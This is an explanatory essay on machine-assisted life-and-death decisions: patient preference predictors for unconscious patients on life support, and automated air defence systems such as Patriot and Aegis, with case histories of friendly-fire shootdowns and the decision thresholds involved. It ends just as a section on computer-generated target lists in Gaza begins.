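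## Predicting whether an unconscious patient would want life support

Patients who want an implanted defibrillator switched off can often say so, but many patients on life support can't say what they want. A stroke or cardiac arrest may have left them in a coma, dependent on a ventilator or feeding tube, and somebody else has to decide whether to continue treatment. Researchers have proposed software that would estimate what such a patient would have chosen. Using this software would come closer than any other medical use of machines to letting a machine decide that a life should end, although most supporters want it only to advise.

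*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of this kind. S, a 26-year-old married woman, survives a cardiac arrest with a severe brain injury. Six months later she depends on tube feeding and is in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

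Cases less extreme than unconsciousness are common. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which, within two days of admission, 47.4% of hospital patients aged 65 or over needed someone else to take part in their treatment decisions.

### Substituted judgement

A surrogate makes medical decisions for a patient who can no longer make them. The surrogate is usually a relative, but doctors may have to take on the role when there is nobody else. In many countries, surrogates must use substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen.

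*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had been able to. The moral claim is that the surrogate ought to make that decision, even if the surrogate would prefer a different one. Software could help answer the question, but data about patients' preferences cannot show that the moral claim is right.

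The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which asks what would be best for the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), a review of the arguments, points out that the patient's preferences matter under both standards. Patients can record their wishes in an advance directive while they are well, but most people never write one, and many directives do not cover the situation that arises.

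### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imaginary scenarios where they could no longer decide, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma and on a ventilator for a few months after a major stroke and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, with 19,526 paired answers.

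Surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) adds that physicians were less accurate than surrogates in several studies.

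Some writers describe surrogates as barely better than chance, but a better baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. If two-thirds of patients give the same answer to a question, someone who always predicts that answer will be right two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss, without knowing anything about the individual patient.

Surrogates also tend to err by predicting that the patient would want treatment, so they are more accurate about patients who do. Their own values may influence them too. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia.

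All these figures concern imagined illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. Nobody can check this directly, because the patient cannot say what they would want.

### From data to a recommendation

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule that ignored everything personal about the patient could match the surrogates' accuracy. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on opinion research, including a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults did not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

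In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The team could use only scenarios that gave enough information, which were probably easier than the rest, and that would explain why surrogates scored so much higher than 68%. Even so, the result is a striking addition to the research on formulas and experts, because the rule was very crude and many of the surrogates had presumably known the patient for decades.

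Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor, which they set out in detail in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work.

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public. Participants give their age, education, religion and similar facts, describe their health, values and experiences, and say which treatments they would want in various scenarios.
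2. Statisticians fit a model that links these characteristics to the answers.
3. When a patient cannot decide, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The model estimates the probability that the patient would refuse a particular treatment.
5. The surrogate and the doctors consider this estimate along with whatever else they know about the patient.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate who has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar men would not want antibiotics in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would not want them either.

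The evidence would still mislead them about the one man in ten who feels differently. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version. Engineers would fine-tune an existing large language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, in this case text by or about one person.

1. The patient, ideally while still well, agrees to the use of the predictor and rules out any sources they consider misleading, such as old social media posts. If the patient never did so, the surrogate might give permission.
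2. Engineers gather the patient's health records, past treatment decisions, emails and other writings. They may also have the patient's answers to questionnaires, or to a series of choices between imaginary treatments.
3. They fine-tune the model, running it through the medically relevant text more often so that this text has more influence.
4. A doctor or surrogate describes the medical situation and asks what the patient would choose.
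5. The model predicts the choice, how certain the patient would be about it, and how far the patient would want relatives to take part.
6. The surrogate and the doctors weigh the prediction against other evidence.

In S's case, such a model might find signs in her own writing that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women her age would not.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that they are working on a prototype of the personalised version but have not completed or formally tested it.

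In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Rid and Wendler's version. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, the second used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The team repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did.

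*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* (2024), which used Swiss data from the same survey programme, found that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811 participants, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time, only about five percentage points below the best model's accuracy.

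Language models have predicted other medical choices with similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of choices between two treatments. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% when given five of a patient's earlier answers to 64% when given ten, then levelled off. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, the data behind this line of research came from 50 synthetic patients, modelled on real ones, who each answered 48 questions about cancer treatment.

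The same group cautions in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that results of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. It was therefore unclear whether a language model could detect how patients differ, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may do better.

Earp and colleagues place more hope in a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched participants' answers to a social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that something like 85% accuracy on medical preferences would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right.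 If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time.

None of these tests involved a decision about a real unconscious patient. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reported in October 2025 that researchers at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle were preparing a pilot and hoped for predictions that were right about two-thirds of the time. Only patients who recover can confirm a prediction, and their wishes may have changed by then.

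### When a probability is high enough

Suppose a predictor works well and estimates a probability of 0.8 that a patient would refuse life support. Whether the doctors should withdraw it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment. *W* is the cost of wrongly ending treatment, and *C* is the cost of wrongly continuing it, where cost means harm or wrong to the patient and not money. Withdrawing treatment is a mistake if the patient would have wanted it, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Continuing is a mistake if the patient would have refused, so its expected cost is *pC*. Withdrawing has the lower expected cost when

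(1 − *p*)*W* < *pC*, which is the same as *p* > *W*/(*W* + *C*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly ending treatment is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so a probability of 0.8 is not enough to justify ending treatment. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

How bad each kind of error is judged to be can change a decision even when the evidence stays the same. Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* that 69% of 5,373 older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment in scenarios of severe disability or pain. If doctors know only that a patient belongs to this group and is in such a condition, the probability *p* that the patient would reject treatment is about 0.69. They should continue treatment if wrongly ending it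 is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, because the threshold for withdrawal is then 0.9. They should withdraw it if wrongly ending it is only twice as bad, because the threshold is then 0.67.

Better prediction makes a difference by distinguishing patients who would very probably refuse treatment from those whose wishes are less certain. In an invented group of 100 patients, 70 would refuse treatment, but at first nobody can tell which ones. A predictor then finds 40 patients with a *p* of 0.95, of whom 38 would refuse. Of the other 60, 32 would refuse, so their *p* is about 0.53.

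| Invented case | Treatment wrongly ended | Treatment wrongly continued | Total cost if *W* = 9 and *C* = 1 | Total cost if *W* = 1 and *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue for all 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Withdraw from all 100 | 30 | 0 | 270 | 30 |
| Withdraw only from the 40 | 2 | 32 | 50 | 34 |

When wrongly ending treatment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the predictor reduces the lowest possible total harm from 70 to 50. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the doctors do best by withdrawing treatment from everyone, with or without the predictor. The predictor gives the same probabilities in both cases, and making it more accurate could not show which weighting of the mistakes is right.

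The example also shows a weakness in the published tests. Refusal is the more likely answer in both groups, so a predictor limited to yes or no would predict refusal for everyone and be right 70% of the time, no better than someone who knew only the overall share. An average accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't show whether a predictor can identify the patients whose wishes are nearly certain. Researchers would also have to test whether about 95 of every 100 patients with an estimate of 0.95 would refuse. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound confident whether or not their answers are likely to be right.

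Most people would probably set *W* higher than *C*, because death is irreversible, whereas doctors can stop treatment later. But waiting can also do harm. While doctors wait, a patient who might have died soon after coming off a ventilator may begin to breathe unaided and then live for years in a condition they would have hated. Surrogates tend to predict that the patient would want treatment, which may partly reflect a high *W* if they are saying what they would dare to do instead of what the patient would want.

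A predictor could perhaps estimate how the patient would have weighed being given unwanted life support against being denied life support they wanted. Some people dread unwanted treatment more than an early death. Someone would still have to deliberate morally about whether the patient's view should settle the matter, and how sure to be of that view before acting on it.

The prognosis is also uncertain. A patient may want treatment only if the chance of recovering their mental abilities is at least 25%. If doctors can only estimate that chance at between 10% and 40%, knowing exactly what the patient wants will not settle whether to treat them. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues that predictors have to suit the decisions doctors face, and uses severe brain injury as its example.

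### Predictions and choices

Critics of preference predictors argue that even an accurate prediction of a patient's decision does not count as the patient's own decision. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) reports an Italian ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically have the status of an expressed wish. A person may have written that they would rather die than live in a nursing home, but not have intended doctors to act on it.

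Supporters reply that relatives are also only predicting, and are often wrong. This is a good reply to people who trust relatives because they know the patient. It is weaker when the patient has appointed a surrogate, because the surrogate's authority comes partly from the patient's choice, not only from skill at predicting.

Patients could give a predictor similar authority. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people might state in an advance directive whether they wanted a surrogate or the predictor to determine their treatment. Another proposal is for software to draft the directive while the person is well. The person could then correct and approve the draft, which would make it their own choice rather than a prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* also argues for tools that help people to decide for themselves.

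Some critics think that respecting a patient requires understanding their reasons, which they believe a machine cannot do. Earp and colleagues reply that people do not require this of relatives. If a grandfather has said that he would not want treatment if he were in a coma with little chance of recovery, his family can respect his wish without understanding it. A language model might also cite evidence that people can judge, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live on after a stroke like the one his friend's father had.

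In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani argues that if there is evidence of what the patient would want, doctors and relatives don't need a personalised predictor, and if there isn't, the predictor has nothing useful to learn from. This leaves out cases where the evidence is weak clues scattered through thousands of messages, which software may combine better than people can. But nobody has shown that everyday emails contain enough clues about life support for this to work.

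Relatives may know a decisive fact that a population model would miss (Meehl's "broken leg"), such as that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood in all circumstances. Doctors should therefore ask the family before looking at a prediction, even if the model is more accurate on average.

### Changing preferences and biased data

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes a review of research on end-of-life wishes that found most patients' preferences were stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. Preferences can even change during a planning session. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype AI agent to make decisions for them by working through five scenarios, and nine revised at least one stated preference while doing so. One participant said that the scenarios, unlike a multiple-choice form, revealed small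 differences that could change a decision.

If 30% of people would give a different answer by the time they fall ill, even a perfect record of their earlier answers would be right only 70% of the time. This is a rough calculation because the studies covered different periods and illnesses, but surrogates and software are already right about 70% of the time. Better software may therefore raise accuracy only slightly unless it also has recent information about the patient. Supporters of the software can fairly reply that changing preferences affect advance directives and relatives' memories in the same way.

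Survey answers may also rest on false beliefs. In the Swiss resuscitation study, only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after being resuscitated outside it, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on such answers might accurately predict what people say but not what they would choose if they knew the odds. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving participants the facts first.

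Bias can also come from the choice of data. A survey may include few people from a minority whose wishes differ from the majority's, and social media posts often show only what someone wants others to see. A fine-tuned language model may rely on common opinions in its original training data when it has little other information. Engineers can measure a predictor's errors separately for each group, which is harder to do for thousands of relatives. But this requires enough people in each group, and the Swiss sample of 1,811 would include only a handful from many minorities.

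### The family's part

Making these decisions can harm surrogates. Howard and colleagues cite a French study in which a third of family members of intensive-care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* summarises a 2011 review of 40 studies by Wendler and Rid, in which at least a third of surrogates suffered from stress, guilt or doubt. Knowing what the patient would have wanted was the factor that most often eased the burden. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped.

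A good predictor might therefore comfort families as well as improve decisions, but nobody has tested this, and a prediction that contradicts the family could add to their guilt. Other plausible ways of comforting families have not helped. According to Howard and colleagues, meetings that gave families information and emotional support did not reduce anxiety or depression, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

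Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people with recent experience as surrogates, and 21 supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. The other five would not have used one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many participants thought surrogates should control how the predictor was used, even if the patient had wanted something else. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care, or that it would be biased against minorities.

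Many patients want their family to decide for them, though some seem to want this because they assume their relatives know their wishes. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong. Leaving the family out would disregard at least those patients' clear wishes about how doctors should reach the decision.

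### Advising and deciding

Shalowitz and colleagues noted that a predictor could either inform surrogates or replace them. A few writers argue for replacement if the machine is more accurate and less biased. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to supplement people's judgement in most cases, and want hospital rules to leave relatives and medical staff responsible for the decision.

The difference depends partly on what the software displays. If it shows a 0.85 probability that the patient would refuse treatment, the people reading it choose the threshold. A recommendation to withdraw treatment already depends on somebody's view of *W* and *C*, even if nobody has written it down. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, 2024) took the second approach in a study of 50 simulated patients, where language models recommended treatment based on a clinical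 note and a profile of the patient's values. A hospital that wanted to save money could lower the threshold in such a system without making any individual prediction less accurate, so the fear of being denied care is reasonable.

Relatives may also find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction, particularly if doctors expect them to justify doing so. Automation bias could then lead people to treat the prediction as a decision rather than advice. As a precaution, relatives and doctors could record what they think the patient would want, and why, before they see the prediction. If it differs from their view, they could look for facts missing from either their judgement or the prediction.

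This would be hardest to maintain in a case like S's. If her husband and parents cannot agree and the doctors side with whomever the software supports, its output determines whether she lives, even though a doctor signs the order. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who criticised the personalised predictor, argue that software should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to resolve such disputes. The 2025 and 2026 tests fall far short of that standard. For a patient with no relatives, friends or written wishes, a modestly accurate prediction may still be better than a doctor's guess, but no one who knew the patient could tell the doctor what the software had missed.

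## Air defence systems that fire in seconds

A family deciding about life support usually has days or weeks. The crew of an air defence system may have only a minute, or less against some missiles, to work out whether a symbol on a screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Engineers have therefore built systems that can fire without human approval. Errors can start with the equipment or with the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot system displayed missiles that did not exist, and its crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the equipment on an American cruiser tracked an airliner correctly, but the crew misread the data and shot it down.

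### How Patriot classifies a target

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, launchers and control stations that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes how it works in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

1. The radar detects an object, and software follows it as a "track".
2. The software classifies the track from its flight path and other features. It may label it an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals.
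3. The system sends out a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. Silence counts as a sign of an enemy, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is silent too.
4. The crew considers what else it knows and applies the rules of engagement, the orders that say when it may fire.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
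6. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Semi-automatic mode therefore keeps a human in the loop, while automatic mode keeps a human on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

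### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and both airmen were killed.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have used a second, simpler IFF code, but nobody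 had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of nearby air traffic.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

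Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. This precaution failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 in the area. The Register (2004) names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White.

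An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army had trained them to do. A reprimand would have made the officer a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for choices that others had made long before.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions. It found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with many friendly aircraft in the sky, and the board wanted operators to have more control. But it judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending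 and destroyed at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### Few errors, many friendly aircraft

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare. The same would be true of a defibrillator attached to everyone who faints. Suppose that software recognises 99% of enemy missiles and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. A crew reviews every alarm and catches nine out of ten false ones, but also rejects one in ten real ones.

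| Invented case | Long air campaign | Mass missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 40,000 | 100 |
| Enemy missiles | 10 | 200 |
| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | 40 | 0.1 |
| Missiles labelled correctly | 9.9 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are friendly | 80% | 0.05% |
| Aircraft saved by the crew's veto | 36 | 0.09 |
| Extra missiles let through by the veto | 1 | 20 |

The software and the crew each perform equally well in both cases. In the air campaign, the veto saves 36 aircraft and lets through one missile, while in the mass attack it lets through 20 missiles and saves almost no aircraft. Engineers would have to cut the error rate to less than one in 40,000 flights to bring the expected number of false alarms in the campaign below one.

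The real figures from 2003 show the same pattern. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board adds that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of failure each time could lead to a shootdown.

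### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares Aegis's recordings with what the crew reported at the time.

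| | Recorded data | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when hit | Descending rapidly |
| IFF signal | A civilian code | A military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Veering into an attack position |

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which Flight 655 took off. Local orders labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and at one point the ship heeled in a hard turn at 30 knots.

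Early in the flight, an operator picked up the military code once. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. From then on, most of the air defence team believed they were tracking an F-14, though one officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, which fitted the team's belief.

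In the last minute or so, the sailor responsible for tracking information began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his screen would have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators attributed this to fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that don't fit and perceive what they expect. Three others supported his report, but they may only have heard it from him.

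The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout on his own console. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". An inexperienced officer had taken over his usual post, which removed another possible check. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show changes in altitude. He had already declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. When it was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute to make the final decision.

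The two commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, since an aircraft at that height could still attack and nothing had proved this one harmless. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe had told the public that the airliner was diving.

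If Crowe is right, the crew's misreading was only part of the problem, because a rule that treats every unidentified aircraft from a busy airport as an enemy gives an airliner only minutes to show that it is civilian. A fully automatic system following the same rule might also have fired on Flight 655. Aegis recorded the climb correctly, but it was not designed to identify types of aircraft.

### Automation bias and the work of supervising

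Hawley considers automation bias, or unwarranted trust in the system, a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. He calls it "automation misuse". The crew of the Vincennes trusted one another over the machine, so their case is not an example of this bias. In both cases, though, people accepted a classification as settled and stopped checking it.

Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper on the risks of automated air defence. Patriot had seemed to do well in automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and he thought the success had made the army complacent. He could not persuade the army to be more careful, and it went on to cut training and use less experienced crews. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

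The general in charge of the army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are naturally bad at this job. Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. Operators who rarely control an engagement themselves also lose their sense of how the system behaves, so they notice trouble late and take longer to step in. Simulators help, but crews can't easily rehearse the extreme situations in which they are most needed. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

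After the incidents of 2003, the army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight before firing, and began to train crews on similar incidents. Trainees learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. But as of 2017, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley wanted training built around hard cases instead of rote drills, because crews who have only practised procedures handle surprises as badly as the software does.

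This makes the Defense Science Board's remedy look incomplete, because more operator control helps only if the operators have the skill and information to use it.

### Shootdowns from 2024 to 2026

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen in the first jet ejected safely. The navy's findings, published a year later, describe the kinds of failure seen in both 1988 and 2003.

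TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had been failing for some time and that its data link to other units kept dropping out. The sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working. They had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile, like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the fleet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer responsible went almost five minutes without ordering a ceasefire.

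According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the mistake resulted from too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged it strongly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The investigators called its captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and he lost his command. Their verdict was much harsher than the one the captain of the Vincennes received. The navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing problems with Aegis, including an IFF problem that affected ships across the fleet.

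More shootdowns followed in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible, rather than a ground battery such as Patriot.

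On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports the preliminary official finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The pilot survived. Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026) cites an official who said that a second F-16 may have locked on to the jet while trying to intercept a cruise missile. Another official said in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* that near misses of this kind have been common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them. If these early accounts are right, a trained pilot can still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

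The cause of one earlier loss is disputed. A Ukrainian pilot died when his F-16 crashed during a Russian attack in August 2024. Portfolio's *Incidens történt* (2025) repeats a report that a Patriot shot it down because the United States had supplied the battery with its data link switched off, but neither government has confirmed this. Hodunova's *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'* (2024) reports that two senior American officers thought a Patriot was unlikely to be the cause.

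### Automatic fire or a human veto

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that people could not cope with such an attack if they had to approve each shot or even supervised too closely. Requiring human permission can also prevent a system from firing in time. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, forbade crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

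Automatic fire can save lives on average even when most alarms are false. As with life support, the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a missile would kill *L* people and shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill *F*, firing saves lives on average when the probability of a real missile is above *F*/(*F* + *L*). In an invented case with 50 people at risk on the ground and two in the aircraft, the threshold is 2/52, or about 4%. In the air campaign above, 20% of the alarms are real, so firing at all of them would lead to fewer deaths than ignoring them. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to 290/340, or about 85%.

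But crews can often do better than either by waiting or looking for more evidence. This is the best argument for a veto. A person may know that a friendly jet is due back or that an airliner has just taken off, which are decisive facts like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited a little before firing. A veto is much less useful when the crew's information about nearby aircraft is as poor as the machine's, as it was for the crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg.

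One compromise is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to respond and are harder to confuse with aircraft. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were already set up this way, but the safeguard failed because of a false track. Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have prevented the shootdown, but the Defense Science Board found that American systems in the 2003 war could not reliably match their tracks with one another.

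Much of the useful human judgement can come before the battle. Doctors reduced inappropriate shocks from implanted defibrillators by changing the devices' settings, and commanders can likewise narrow the criteria for identifying a missile to fit the weapons the enemy has. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. People can make these decisions without a one-minute deadline, and others can check them. The decisions cannot cover everything, so crews still need to be able to stop a launch and to practise doing so.

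An air defence system that correctly intercepts a missile usually kills nobody, unlike a weapon aimed at people. The objections to letting it fire by itself are therefore mainly about mistakes, which armies can reduce with better identification, training and settings. Lack of time is also a valid excuse here, but it seldom is for an officer who approves names or buildings on a computer-generated target list.

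## Computer-generated target lists in Gaza

In the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers approved air strikes in Gaza on people and buildings that software had helped to find. Unlike a Patriot crew, they could in principle have taken the time to check each target carefully. Intelligence officers who took part have described checks that lasted seconds. The Israeli military denies this and calls the software an aid to its analysts.

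Of the two best-known systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps to find fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps to find people, according to IEMed (2025), a policy institute in Barcelona.

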